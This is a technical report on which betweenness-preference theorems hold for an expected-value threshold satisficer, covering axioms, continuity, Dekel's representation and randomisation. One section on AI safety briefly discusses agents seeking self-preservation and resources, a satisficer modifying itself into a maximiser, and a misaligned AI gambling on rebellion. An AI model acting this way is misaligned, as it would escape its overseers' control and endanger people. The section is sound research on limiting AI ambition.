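# Which Results About Betweenness Preferences Hold for Expected-Value Threshold Satisficers

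## Lotteries, the independence axiom and agents with an expected-value threshold

In choice under risk, an agent knows the probability of each outcome but not which one will happen. The orthodox rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Economists have also developed theories for agents who break this rule in limited ways. One family of these theories rests on the betweenness axiom, under which an agent who finds two gambles equally good finds every random mix of them just as good. Theorists have proved a fair amount about such agents, including how they plan ahead and when they are willing to randomise.

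An expected-value threshold satisficer cares only about whether a gamble's expected utility reaches some threshold. It satisfies the betweenness axiom, but this alone does not settle whether the theorems about betweenness preferences apply to it.

### Lotteries, mixtures and trees

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. "10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0" is a lottery, and so is a sure outcome such as "5 for certain". Here 10, 0 and 5 are utilities, not dollars. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each utility times its probability, so the first lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

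Utilities of this kind come from preferences over lotteries in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then look for the chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam as the consolation prize) that makes the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok lands at 4, and nothing about the person has changed. (A threshold has to move with the scale: 3/4 on the old one is 4 on the new one.)

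An agent weakly prefers p to q if it regards p as at least as good as q. If it also weakly prefers q to p, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers p. A maximiser is an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility. It strictly prefers the gamble on 10 to a sure 5 and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 6.

A mixture is a lottery over lotteries. Toss a fair coin, play the gamble on 10 if it lands heads and take a sure 2 if it lands tails. Multiplying through, this gives 10 with probability 0.3, 2 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2. Its expected utility is 4, halfway between 6 and 2. In general, if a mixture gives p with probability a and q with probability 1 − a, then

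EU(ap + (1 − a)q) = a × EU(p) + (1 − a) × EU(q).

The expected utility of a mixture of lotteries always lies between the expected utilities of its parts, and many of the properties of threshold agents follow from this.

Sequential choices are usually drawn as a decision tree, in which the agent picks the branch at each decision node and a random event determines it at each chance node. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 5 and a coin toss. Tails pays 2. Heads leads to another decision node, where the agent can take 6 or 10. A plan lists a choice for every decision node, and the agent settles on it before the coin lands. The plans here reduce to three lotteries: a sure 5; an even chance of 2 or 6, with expected value 4; and an even chance of 2 or 10, with expected value 6. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) uses this reduction to connect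 behaviour in trees with preferences over lotteries.

### What independence adds, and why some theorists weakened it

Why rank lotteries by expected utility at all? The classic answer is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s, which derives the rule from four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
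- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: if p is at least as good as q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves p's mixture at least as good as q's.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function. For example, suppose a maximiser prefers a sure 6 to a sure 4. Mixing each half-and-half with a sure 10 gives lotteries worth 8 and 7, which halves the gap but preserves the ranking, as independence requires.

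Starmer (2000) explains in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* that completeness, transitivity and continuity guarantee only that some function V assigns a number to each lottery, with higher numbers for better lotteries. V can still take many forms. Adding independence restricts it to a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities, and Starmer credits this axiom with most of expected utility theory's empirical content.

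It is also the axiom that people break. The French economist Maurice Allais designed the best-known counterexample in 1953. Imagine choosing between

- $1 million for sure, and
- $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

Now imagine choosing between

- $1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing, and
- $5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

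Many people choose the sure $1 million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, but no utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility. Suppose u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the sure million means u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), which simplifies to the opposite inequality. The pairs differ only in the remaining 89% of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under independence, that shared part should not affect the choice.

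Fishburn (1988), surveying the work that followed Allais, describes violations of the independence axiom as systematic and predictable. This makes them hard to dismiss as human error, since errors ought to scatter. He says theorists looked for alternatives that would accommodate the violations while keeping most of expected utility's mathematical convenience. Betweenness was one result of that search.

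### Straight lines that need not be parallel

Betweenness is easiest to see in a diagram. Suppose there are three outcomes, with utilities 0, 4 and 10. A lottery over them gives the 0 with probability x, the 10 with probability y and the 4 with probability 1 − x − y. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, with the sure 4 at the bottom left, the sure 0 at the bottom right and the sure 10 at the top. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the line segment between them.

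For a maximiser, the lotteries worth some fixed amount v are those with 10y + 4(1 − x − y) = v, or equivalently y = (v − 4)/6 + (2/3)x. This is a straight line with slope 2/3 for every v, so the maximiser's indifference lines are parallel.

If an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, betweenness makes it indifferent among all the lotteries on the line joining them, so its indifference lines are straight. Betweenness allows these lines to have different slopes, but independence requires them to be parallel.

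Weighted utility theory, which Chew (1983) developed in *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean* and Fishburn axiomatised in the same year, shows how the lines can tilt. Each outcome has a weight g as well as a utility u, and the value of a lottery is

V(p) = Σ p(x)g(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)g(x).

If the middle outcome has a weight of 1/2 and the other two have a weight of 1, setting V equal to v and multiplying out the denominator still gives a linear equation in the probabilities, so the indifference lines stay straight. But their slope is now (4 + v)/(16 − v), which is 3/7 on the line for v = 2 and 1 on the line for v = 6. The lines get steeper toward the top of the triangle, and steeper lines mean more aversion to risk. This pattern fits people's choices in Allais's problems, since they gamble more freely near the bottom-right corner, where a bad outcome is likely anyway.

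Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, replaced independence with betweenness and characterised the whole class of preferences that satisfy it, which includes weighted utility as a special case. Dekel wanted preferences that fit the Allais pattern and also have two properties that betweenness guarantees. The first is that no mixture is worse than the worse of its parts, which the standard proof that games have a Nash equilibrium requires. The second is that no mixture is better than the better of its parts, which earlier work had tied to consistent choice over time. More recently, Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, uses the same class to ask whether random choices reveal the preferences behind them.

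In the literature, "betweenness" refers to two conditions that are not equivalent for threshold agents. Gul and Lantto use the indifference form, which requires that if two lotteries are equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too. From here on, "betweenness" means this form. Strict betweenness requires that if p is better than q, every proper mixture of the two is worse than p and better than q. Dekel's axiom includes both conditions. *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (Akita, 2024) assumes only the strict condition and derives the indifference form from it, using completeness, transitivity and continuity.

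### The threshold agent

Given a utility function and a threshold t, a lottery is acceptable if its expected utility is at least t, and unacceptable otherwise. The threshold agent strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when p is acceptable and q is not, and is otherwise indifferent between them. Equivalently, it ranks lotteries by a function that equals 1 on acceptable lotteries and 0 on unacceptable ones, so its preferences are complete and transitive.

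With t = 5, this agent is indifferent between a sure 6 and a sure 9, and also between a sure 0 and a sure 4. In the triangle, the lotteries with an expected value of exactly 5 lie on the line y = 1/6 + (2/3)x. The lotteries on or above this line form one indifference set and those below it form another, whereas a maximiser's indifference sets are parallel lines.

Any mixture of two acceptable lotteries is acceptable, because its expected utility lies between theirs, and the same holds for unacceptable lotteries. Betweenness therefore holds, though strict betweenness does not. Independence fails. If the threshold is 5, the agent is indifferent between a sure utility of 4 and a sure utility of 0, since both are unacceptable. But mixing each half-and-half with a sure 8 gives expected utilities of 6 and 4, and only the first is acceptable.

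The definition describes the agent's preferences but does not specify which acceptable lottery it picks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses a satisficer that chooses uniformly at random among the lotteries at or above the threshold. An agent with the same preferences but a different tie-breaking rule would behave differently.

### Satisficers in writing on AI

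The main source on the threshold agent in the AI literature is *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011). Armstrong distinguishes an agent content with a certain level of expected utility from one content with a certain level of utility, and notes that the second is just maximising a bounded utility function. In Armstrong's example, utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9. An agent with a target for expected utility can stop once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It has no reason to build more or to keep recounting the ones it has.

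The distinction is easy to lose. LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, has a wiki entry defining a satisficer as aiming at "a set level of utility", which on a literal reading is the bounded maximiser. Three lotteries are enough to tell the agents apart, again with a threshold of 5:

| Agent | Sure 5 | 10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | Sure 4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 5 | 6 | 4 | gamble, sure 5, sure 4 |
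| Threshold agent | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | sure 5 and gamble tied, then sure 4 |
| Maximiser of utility capped at 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | sure 5, sure 4, gamble |
| Maximiser of the chance of getting at least 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | sure 5, gamble, sure 4 |

Ordinary expected utility theory is insufficient only for the threshold agent. The two bounded agents in the table each maximise the expectation of some function of the outcome, so they satisfy independence and the theory covers them completely.

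AI safety researchers are interested in limited ambition because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, almost any goal, pursued by maximising reward, gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, which can bring it into conflict with people. An agent that stops at "enough" looks safer, but how much safer is open to doubt. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that an agent with a target of 9 expected paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expectation is 10. Armstrong himself argued that a satisficer able to modify itself could meet its target by becoming a maximiser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a more practical objection, that restricting how hard a system optimises would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard.

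A related proposal does not use thresholds. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to choose, for example, $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that a misaligned AI would often take a modest payment over a gamble on rebellion. Forethought has noted in reply to a reader that such risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility. The threshold agent's preferences are incompatible with it, at least under the utilities that define the threshold, so betweenness theory is the natural place to look for results about this agent.

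Theorems about betweenness preferences rarely assume betweenness alone. Dekel's representation needs strict betweenness. Gul and Lantto's theorem on decision trees needs continuity, and needs the agent to prefer any lottery that stochastically dominates another, such as a sure 9 over a sure 6. The threshold agent is indifferent between those two. This report examines which of the theorems still hold for that agent.

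## Which axioms the threshold agent satisfies and which it fails

Dekel's 1986 theorem assumes four axioms: ordering, solvability (a mild form of continuity), monotonicity and betweenness. Later theorems about betweenness preferences mostly assume these four or close variants, so they make a good checklist. The threshold agent satisfies ordering and solvability, fails monotonicity, and satisfies only half of the betweenness axiom. In what follows, outcomes range from 0 to 10, so some lotteries are acceptable and some are not.

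### Two forms of betweenness

A mixture's expected utility lies between those of its parts, so both of the agent's classes are convex, meaning each contains every mixture of its members. Two lotteries tie only when they are in the same class, so any mixture of them ties with both, and betweenness holds in its indifference form.

The agent also satisfies a slightly stronger version of betweenness, used in *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello 2020). It requires that if p is at least as good as q, every mixture of them is no better than p and no worse than q. The case of a tie is already covered. If p is acceptable and q is not, an acceptable mixture ties with p and is better than q, while an unacceptable one ties with q and is worse than p. The condition allows both. In the usual vocabulary, the agent's preferences are quasi-convex (no mixture is better than the better of its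 parts) and quasi-concave (no mixture is worse than the worse of its parts).

Strict betweenness requires that when an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it ranks every proper mixture of the two strictly between them. That takes at least three levels, and the threshold agent has only two. Every mixture therefore ties with one of the two lotteries, so the axiom fails for every pair the agent ranks strictly. For example, with a threshold of 5, a mixture that gives 10 with probability a and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 10a, so it ties with a sure 10 when a is at least 0.5 and with a sure 0 when a is smaller.

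While sketching the idea behind the theorem, Dekel remarks that "thick indifference sets are ruled out (by A4)", where A4 is the betweenness axiom with both its conditions. In the triangle of three-outcome lotteries, a thick indifference set is one that covers an area instead of a line. The strict half of A4 excludes such sets. Suppose p lies in the interior of a thick set and some lottery r is better than p. A small enough step from p towards r leads to a lottery that is still in the set, so it ties with p. But that lottery is a proper mixture of p and r, so strict betweenness makes it better than p. The threshold agent has thick indifference sets, since two of them fill the whole triangle.

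### Ordering holds, and continuity depends on the version

Ordering holds, since the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Dekel also requires a best and a worst lottery, both of them sure outcomes. A sure 10 and a sure 0 will do. (So will a sure 6 and a sure 4, since the axiom allows ties for best and worst.)

Continuity is harder to assess because economists use the word for several different conditions. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021) explains how they are related. Some of these conditions apply only to three strictly ranked lotteries, and the threshold agent satisfies them vacuously because it never ranks three lotteries strictly.

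| Condition | What it requires | Threshold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solvability | If p is better than q and q better than r, some mixture of p and r ties with q | Holds vacuously |
| Archimedean, three-lottery form | If p is better than q and q better than r, some proper mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse | Holds vacuously |
| Archimedean, two-lottery form | If p is better than q, then p with a little of any r mixed in is still better than q, and q with a little r mixed in is still worse than p | Fails: a sure 5 beats a sure 4, but any admixture of a sure 0 makes the 5 unacceptable |
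| Order-denseness | If p is better than q, some lottery ranks strictly between them | Fails for every such pair |
| Mixture-continuity | The proportions at which a mixture of p and q is at least as good as r form a closed set, as do those at which it is no better than r | Fails: a mixture of 10 and 0 is no better than a sure 4 when the chance of 10 is below 0.5, and that range lacks its endpoint |
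| Closed preference sets | The lotteries at least as good as r form a closed set, as do those no better than r | Fails: sure payoffs of 4.9, 4.99, 4.999 and so on are no better than a sure 4, but their limit, a sure 5, is better |

Solvability is Dekel's second axiom, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's list above states continuity in the same form. Independence is therefore the only axiom on that list that the threshold agent breaks.

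Uyanik and Khan prove that three of the stronger conditions are equivalent for complete and transitive preferences in which the lotteries at least as good as any given one form a convex set. These conditions are the two-lottery Archimedean condition, mixture-continuity, and solvability combined with order-denseness. The threshold agent meets the theorem's assumptions and fails all three conditions. It satisfies solvability, but without order-denseness, solvability does not imply mixture-continuity.

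Solvability can also hold non-vacuously without guaranteeing continuity. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, describe a preference over points in the plane with three levels, according to whether the coordinates sum to less than 1, exactly 1, or more than 1. Any line from the top level to the bottom level crosses the middle one, so solvability holds non-vacuously, but the preference is still discontinuous. The counterpart here would be an agent that treats hitting the threshold exactly as a separate grade.

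Treating the boundary differently would not make the threshold agent's preference continuous. If a lottery with an expected value of exactly 5 counted as unacceptable, the lotteries no better than a sure 4 would form a closed set, but those at least as good as a sure 6 would not. Ghosh and colleagues give a two-level example of this kind. No assignment of the boundary closes both sets, because the space of lotteries is connected, meaning that it cannot be divided into two non-empty closed parts. Gorno and Rivello reach the same conclusion from betweenness. They call a strictly ranked pair with nothing ranked strictly between them a "jump", and prove that a continuous preference satisfying their form of betweenness has no jumps, whereas every strictly ranked pair is a jump for the threshold agent.

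The choice of Archimedean condition matters for at least one published result. Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, show that under a betweenness axiom, any two of completeness, the Archimedean axiom and mixture-continuity imply the third. With the three-lottery Archimedean condition, such a result needs more than the weak forms of betweenness, because the threshold agent satisfies those forms, is complete and meets the three-lottery condition, but is not mixture-continuous.

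### Monotonicity, and why the two forms of betweenness usually coincide

One lottery stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every utility level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The dominating lottery always has the higher expected utility, so it is acceptable whenever the dominated one is. The threshold agent therefore never ranks the dominating lottery lower, which satisfies a weak version of monotonicity. It fails strict monotonicity because it may not rank the dominating lottery higher, as with a sure 9 and a sure 6.

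Dekel's own monotonicity axiom is weaker than a ban on choosing dominated lotteries. It requires that if one sure outcome is better than another, the first stays better when both are mixed with the best outcome or both with the worst, and that equally good outcomes stay equally good. The threshold agent fails this too, as the counterexamples to independence below show. Dropping the axiom would not make the theorem apply to the agent, because the version Dekel proves without it in an appendix still assumes all of A4.

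Strict monotonicity also matters for getting from the indifference form of betweenness to the strict form. Many economists state the indifference form and then use the strict one, as Gul and Lantto do in their work on decision trees. This is usually harmless, since the indifference form implies the strict form for any continuous and strictly monotone preference, as Segal (2023) proves in *∀ or ∃?*. For such preferences, it is even enough that whenever two lotteries tie, at least one proper mixture of them ties with both.

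An agent violates strict betweenness if, for example, it prefers a sure 8 to a sure 0 but is indifferent between the sure 8 and a mixture, F, that gives 8 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

1. A sure 10 is at least as good as the sure 8, and the sure 0 is worse. By continuity, some mixture of 10 and 0 ties with the sure 8. Say it is the even mixture.
2. By the indifference form, every mixture of this even gamble with the sure 8 also ties with the sure 8. Take the one that puts weight 0.4 on the gamble. It gives 10 with probability 0.2, 8 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.2.
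3. This lottery dominates F. It has a better chance of at least 8 (0.8 against 0.75) and a better chance of 10 (0.2 against none). A strictly monotone agent must prefer it to F.
4. But both lotteries tie with the sure 8, so they tie with each other, which is a contradiction.

The first two steps of the argument hold for the threshold agent. Its preferences are not continuous, but the even gamble has an expected value of exactly 5, so the agent is indifferent between it and the sure 8. Step 3 fails. The two lotteries have expected values of 6.8 and 6, so both are acceptable and the agent is indifferent between them, even though one dominates the other. The two forms of betweenness differ for this agent because its preferences are not strictly monotonic.

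### Independence fails in two ways

Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can change the threshold agent's ranking by breaking a tie or by creating one.

- A sure 10 and a sure 5 tie, since both are acceptable. Mixed half-and-half with a sure 0, they are worth 5 and 2.5, and only the first is acceptable.
- A sure 10 is better than a sure 0. Mixed half-and-half with another sure 10, they are worth 10 and 5, and now they tie.

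Only the broken tie violates the axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's list above, under which p's mixture is at least as good as q's whenever p is at least as good as q. The sure 5 is at least as good as the sure 10, but its mixture is worse. The created tie is compatible with this one-way version but violates the two-way version in Segal, which also requires p to be at least as good as q whenever p's mixture is at least as good as q's. Both examples mix sure outcomes with the best or the worst outcome, so both also violate Dekel's monotonicity axiom.

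Mixing never reverses a strict preference, though. Suppose the agent prefers p to q, so that EU(p) ≥ 5 > EU(q), and mix each with r, keeping a proportion a of the original. The difference between the two mixtures is

EU(ap + (1 − a)r) − EU(aq + (1 − a)r) = a × (EU(p) − EU(q)) > 0.

If q's mixture reaches 5, p's mixture does as well. So the agent either still prefers p's mixture or is now indifferent, depending on the proportion. In the example with 10 and 0, the 0's mixture is worth 10(1 − a), so the agent keeps its preference when a is above 0.5 and is indifferent when a is 0.5 or below. By the same calculation, when mixing breaks a tie, the agent prefers the mixture containing the lottery with the higher expected utility.

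The agent also satisfies a very weak form of independence. Segal's version requires only that if p and q tie, then for each r there is at least one proportion at which their mixtures with r also tie. If r is worth more or less than 5, a mixture that is nearly all r works, because both results land on r's side of the threshold. If r is worth exactly 5, any proportion works, because mixing with r keeps acceptable lotteries acceptable and unacceptable ones unacceptable.

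Segal proves that for continuous, strictly monotone preferences, this weak condition implies independence, and so expected utility. The result is striking because no finite set of observed choices could refute the condition. The threshold agent satisfies the condition but not independence, so the theorem depends heavily on its background assumptions.

### Dekel's representation

What does an agent that satisfies all of Dekel's axioms look like? It resembles a maximiser whose utility function varies with how well off it is. Each outcome x has a utility u(x, v) that may depend on the level v, and the value of a lottery p is the one number v that solves

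Σ p(x)u(x, v) = v.

The value v appears on both sides of the equation, so economists call this implicit expected utility. Dekel sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 for every v. Setting them to 0 and 10 works equally well and matches the numbers here.

The weighted-utility agent from the previous section is an example. Its outcomes were 0, 4 and 10, and the middle one had a weight of 1/2. Setting its value equal to v and clearing the denominator gives u(4, v) = 2 + v/2, while the utilities of 0 and 10 stay put. For an even chance of 10 or 4, the equation is

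v = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + v/2) = 6 + v/4,

so v = 8. A maximiser values the same lottery at 7, because its u(4, v) is 4 at every level. Expected utility is exactly the case in which u does not depend on v, as Lin notes.

Each v has its own flat indifference set, which is a line in the triangle and a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart when there are more outcomes. Dekel takes one of these sets, ignores the others, and fills the space with parallel copies of it. The result is the indifference map of an ordinary maximiser whose utility function is u(·, v). Doing this for every v gives the whole representation.

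Dekel's construction uses lengthy geometry. Conlon (1995) gave a shorter proof in *A Simple Proof of a Basic Result in Nonexpected Utility-Theory*, and a later proof by Akita shows clearly where the argument stops applying to the threshold agent. Akita's proof begins with a ladder of lotteries. Rung v gives the best outcome with probability v/10 and the worst outcome otherwise. Strict betweenness makes each rung better than the ones below it. Given continuity as well, every lottery ties with exactly one rung, which gives the lottery its value.

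Next, Akita takes the lotteries at least as good as rung v and the lotteries worse than it. Both sets are convex, so a plane separates them. That plane is a level set of some function that is linear in the probabilities, and any such function is an expected utility. Rescaled to give 0 and 10 at the two ends of the ladder, this function is the theorem's u(·, v). Rung v lies on the plane and has expected utility v under this function, so every lottery that ties with the rung also has expected utility v.

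For the threshold agent, rungs 5 to 10 all tie with one another, and so do all the rungs below 5. A sure 6 ties with rungs 5, 8 and 10, so the proof cannot give it a single value. The separating planes also fail, because the only boundary between better and worse lotteries is the plane where expected utility equals 5. It is the separating plane for rung 8 too, but rung 8 has an expected utility of 8 and does not lie on it.

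No choice of u avoids this. Under any representation of Dekel's kind, rung v has the value v/10 × 10 + (1 − v/10) × 0 = v. An agent with such a representation therefore has a separate indifference level for every number from 0 to 10, but the threshold agent has only two levels.

In 2025, Payró's *Mixture-betweenness* extended the theorem from lotteries to preferences over any compact convex set (roughly, a set that contains its own boundary and all mixtures of its members). One application is to bets on events with no given probabilities, where the level v can affect beliefs instead of utilities. For instance, an investor might think a new technology more likely to succeed when more money is at stake. But Payró's axiom includes strict betweenness, so agents with only two levels fall outside this theorem too.

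### Every strict preference is also the maximiser's

Although the threshold agent falls outside the representation, its preferences are closely related to those of a single maximiser, the one with the same utilities. If the threshold agent strictly prefers p to q, then EU(p) ≥ 5 > EU(q), so the maximiser also strictly prefers p to q. The converse is false, since the maximiser prefers a sure 9 to a sure 6 and the threshold agent is indifferent between them. The threshold agent's ranking is therefore a coarsening of the maximiser's, merging its many levels into two without reversing the order of any.

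Whatever the maximiser would choose from a menu is also a best choice for the threshold agent, because the maximiser shares all of the threshold agent's strict preferences. The two agents can still behave differently, because the threshold agent may have other best choices.

Results about what a maximiser never strictly prefers also hold for the threshold agent. Dekel uses the implicit representation to show that if u(x, v) is concave in money at every level v, the agent is risk averse, meaning that it never strictly prefers to spread a gamble's payoffs out around the same average. The threshold agent has no such representation, but the coarsening fact gives the same conclusion in one step. Suppose the utility of money is its square root. Then $25 for sure is worth 5, while an even chance of $50 or nothing is worth about 3.5. With a threshold of 5 the agent prefers the sure $25, with a threshold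 of 3 it is indifferent, and no threshold makes it prefer the gamble.

The maximiser strictly prefers p to q exactly when at least one threshold agent with the same utilities does. If EU(p) is greater than EU(q), an agent whose threshold equals EU(p) strictly prefers p.

### Smoothing the threshold

Since so many axioms fail because of the sudden step at 5, it is tempting to replace the step with a steep but smooth curve. Suppose the agent scores each lottery by

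1 / (1 + e^(−10(EU − 5))),

which is close to 0 below the threshold and close to 1 above it. A sure 6 scores about 0.99995 and a sure 9 is closer still to 1. The scores are almost equal, but the sure 9 has the higher one, so the agent strictly prefers it. The same goes for any two lotteries with different expected utilities. A strictly increasing function of expected utility ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does, so this agent is the maximiser. Making the curve steeper changes the scores and leaves every preference as it was.

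One compromise is a ramp with flat ends, where the score is 0 up to an expected utility of 4, rises steadily to 1 at 6, and stays at 1 above 6. An agent with this score satisfies every continuity condition in the table above. It also satisfies betweenness in the indifference form, because the lotteries with a given score are those whose expected utility lies in some interval, and any such set is convex. But it fails strict betweenness, because a sure 10 ties with a mixture of 10 and 0 whose expected utility is 7.

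Any other flat stretch causes the same problem. Suppose an agent's score never falls as expected utility rises, but is the same at two levels c < d. Unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, some level e has a different score. If e is above d, mixing a lottery worth c with one worth e can give a lottery worth d. Under strict betweenness, this mixture is better than the lottery worth c, but the two have the same score. If e is below c, mixing a lottery worth d with one worth e can give a lottery worth c, which should be worse than the lottery worth d but has the same score. So among agents that rank lotteries by a non-decreasing score of expected utility and are not indifferent between all of them, only the maximiser satisfies strict betweenness.

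## Choosing by coin toss

An agent that lets a coin decide between two options has chosen a mixture of them. A maximiser never needs to do this, since no mixture has a higher expected utility than the best option in it. It is natural to call such an agent neutral to randomisation, but the label combines three claims:

- No mixture is better than every option in it.
- Mixing equally good options does no harm.
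- The best mixtures contain only the best options.

All of this is true of a maximiser and of any other agent that satisfies both conditions in Dekel's betweenness axiom. The threshold agent also gains nothing by mixing options and loses nothing by mixing tied ones, but its best mixtures can contain very bad options.

The claims concern a single choice from a menu, with no later decisions. They also assume that the agent treats a coin toss between two gambles as one lottery by multiplying the probabilities. People do not reliably do this. Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, report that violations of betweenness were widespread in experiments but less systematic when participants saw the mixture as a gamble over gambles.

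### Mixing never beats every option

If every option on the menu is unacceptable, so is every mixture of them. If some option is acceptable, the agent ranks nothing above it. Either way, at least one pure option is as good as any mixture, so the agent would never pay to choose by coin toss.

People sometimes pay to have a coin flip settle a choice. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review a decade of experiments on deliberate randomisation. In one of their own, 71% of participants gave different answers when asked the same question several times in a row, even though they knew it was being repeated. When offered a coin flip to settle the choice for a fee, 29% accepted. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that an expected-utility agent never strictly prefers to randomise, and that anyone who does violates even betweenness.

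### Mixing ties does no harm

Since mixtures of acceptable options are acceptable, the agent can toss a coin between a sure 6 and a sure 9 at no cost by its own standards. (A maximiser with the same utilities would object, since a fair coin gives up 1.5 compared with the sure 9.)

This depends on the agent being indifferent between the tied options. *Randomization vs. Selection* distinguishes indifference from noncomparability, where an agent has no judgment about which option is better. If the agent is indifferent, randomising is no worse than picking an option deliberately, but systematically randomising between noncomparable options can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money.

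The threshold agent's ties are ordinary indifference, though they somewhat resemble noncomparability. Improving the sure 6 to a sure 7 does not break its tie with the sure 9, and a tie that survives a small improvement usually indicates noncomparability. But if the 6 and the 9 were noncomparable for the agent, it would still prefer the 7 to the 6, and it is indifferent between those as well.

### How much weight a bad option can carry

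The threshold agent does not mind having a bad option in a mixture as long as the average stays at or above the threshold.

Suppose one option is worth a, at or above the threshold t, and another is worth b, below it. A mixture that puts weight w on the bad option is acceptable when

(1 − w)a + wb ≥ t.

Rearranging gives w(a − b) ≤ a − t, so the largest acceptable weight is

w = (a − t)/(a − b).

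With a = 10, b = 0 and t = 5, the limit is 5/10, or 50%. With b = −90 instead, it is 5/100, or 5%. The agent then treats a 5% chance of −90 and a 95% chance of 10 as just as good as 10 for certain.

The table gives the limit for a few other pairs.

| Bad option | Good option worth 6 | Good option worth 10 | Good option worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 0 | 17% | 50% | 95% |
| −90 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
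| −990 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% |

The limit on a bad option's weight is lower when the option is worse, but it reaches zero only if the good option is worth exactly 5. If the good option is worth more than the threshold, the agent will accept some chance of any finite disaster. Compared with the good option alone, the mixture loses w(a − b) in expected utility, and the formula caps this loss at a − t.

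The limit also rises with the value of the good option, because a better option leaves more room above the threshold. The agent tolerates a 5% chance of the −90 when the best option on the menu is worth 10, and a 50% chance when that option is worth 100.

The same problem arises with approximate equilibria in game theory. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is within ε of the most that player could get, given what the others do, so each player meets the standard of a threshold agent whose threshold is the best available payoff minus ε. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) observe in *Approximate Well-supported Nash Equilibria Below Two-thirds* that this allows a player to put some probability on a strategy that is arbitrarily far from the best. That probability can be at most ε/(a − b), where a is the best payoff and b is the worse strategy's payoff. If payoffs run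 from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a player can use a strategy with a payoff of 0 with probability 0.05, even when another strategy has a payoff of 1.

A stricter concept, the well-supported equilibrium, rules this out by requiring every strategy that a player uses to be within ε of the best. Rubinstein (2014), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, studies games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others. In these games, finding a well-supported equilibrium with tolerance ε reduces to finding an ordinary approximate one with a tolerance of order ε². The weight formula helps explain why. If a player's total shortfall is at most ε², strategies more than ε short of the best can carry a combined weight of at most ε²/ε = ε. Moving that weight elsewhere changes the other players' payoffs only slightly.

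### A slice instead of a face

With a menu of three options worth 10, 6 and 0, the mixtures fill a triangle with one option at each corner. The threshold agent accepts the corners at 10 and 6, the whole edge between them, and much of the interior. On the edge between 10 and 0, it accepts mixtures that give the 0 a probability of up to 1/2. On the edge between 6 and 0, the limit is 1/6. The straight line through these two limit points cuts off the corner at 0. The agent accepts every mixture on the line or on the side away from that corner, which is 7/12 of the triangle's area.

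Strict betweenness puts much tighter limits on an agent's set of best mixtures. The set must be a face, meaning all the mixtures of one or more of the options. In a triangle, a face is a corner, an edge or the whole triangle.

To see why, we can split any mixture that gives positive weight to both best options and worse ones into two lotteries, one over the best options and one over the worse. The first lottery ties with the best options, because they tie with one another. The second is no better than the best option in it, so it is worse than the first. The original mixture is a proper mixture of the two, so by strict betweenness it is also worse than the first. This leaves only mixtures made up entirely of best options, and they all tie.

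The maximiser's face is the corner at 10. If an agent with strict betweenness were indifferent between the first two options and preferred both to the third, its face would be the edge joining them. The threshold agent also ranks those two options joint best, but its slice extends well beyond that edge.

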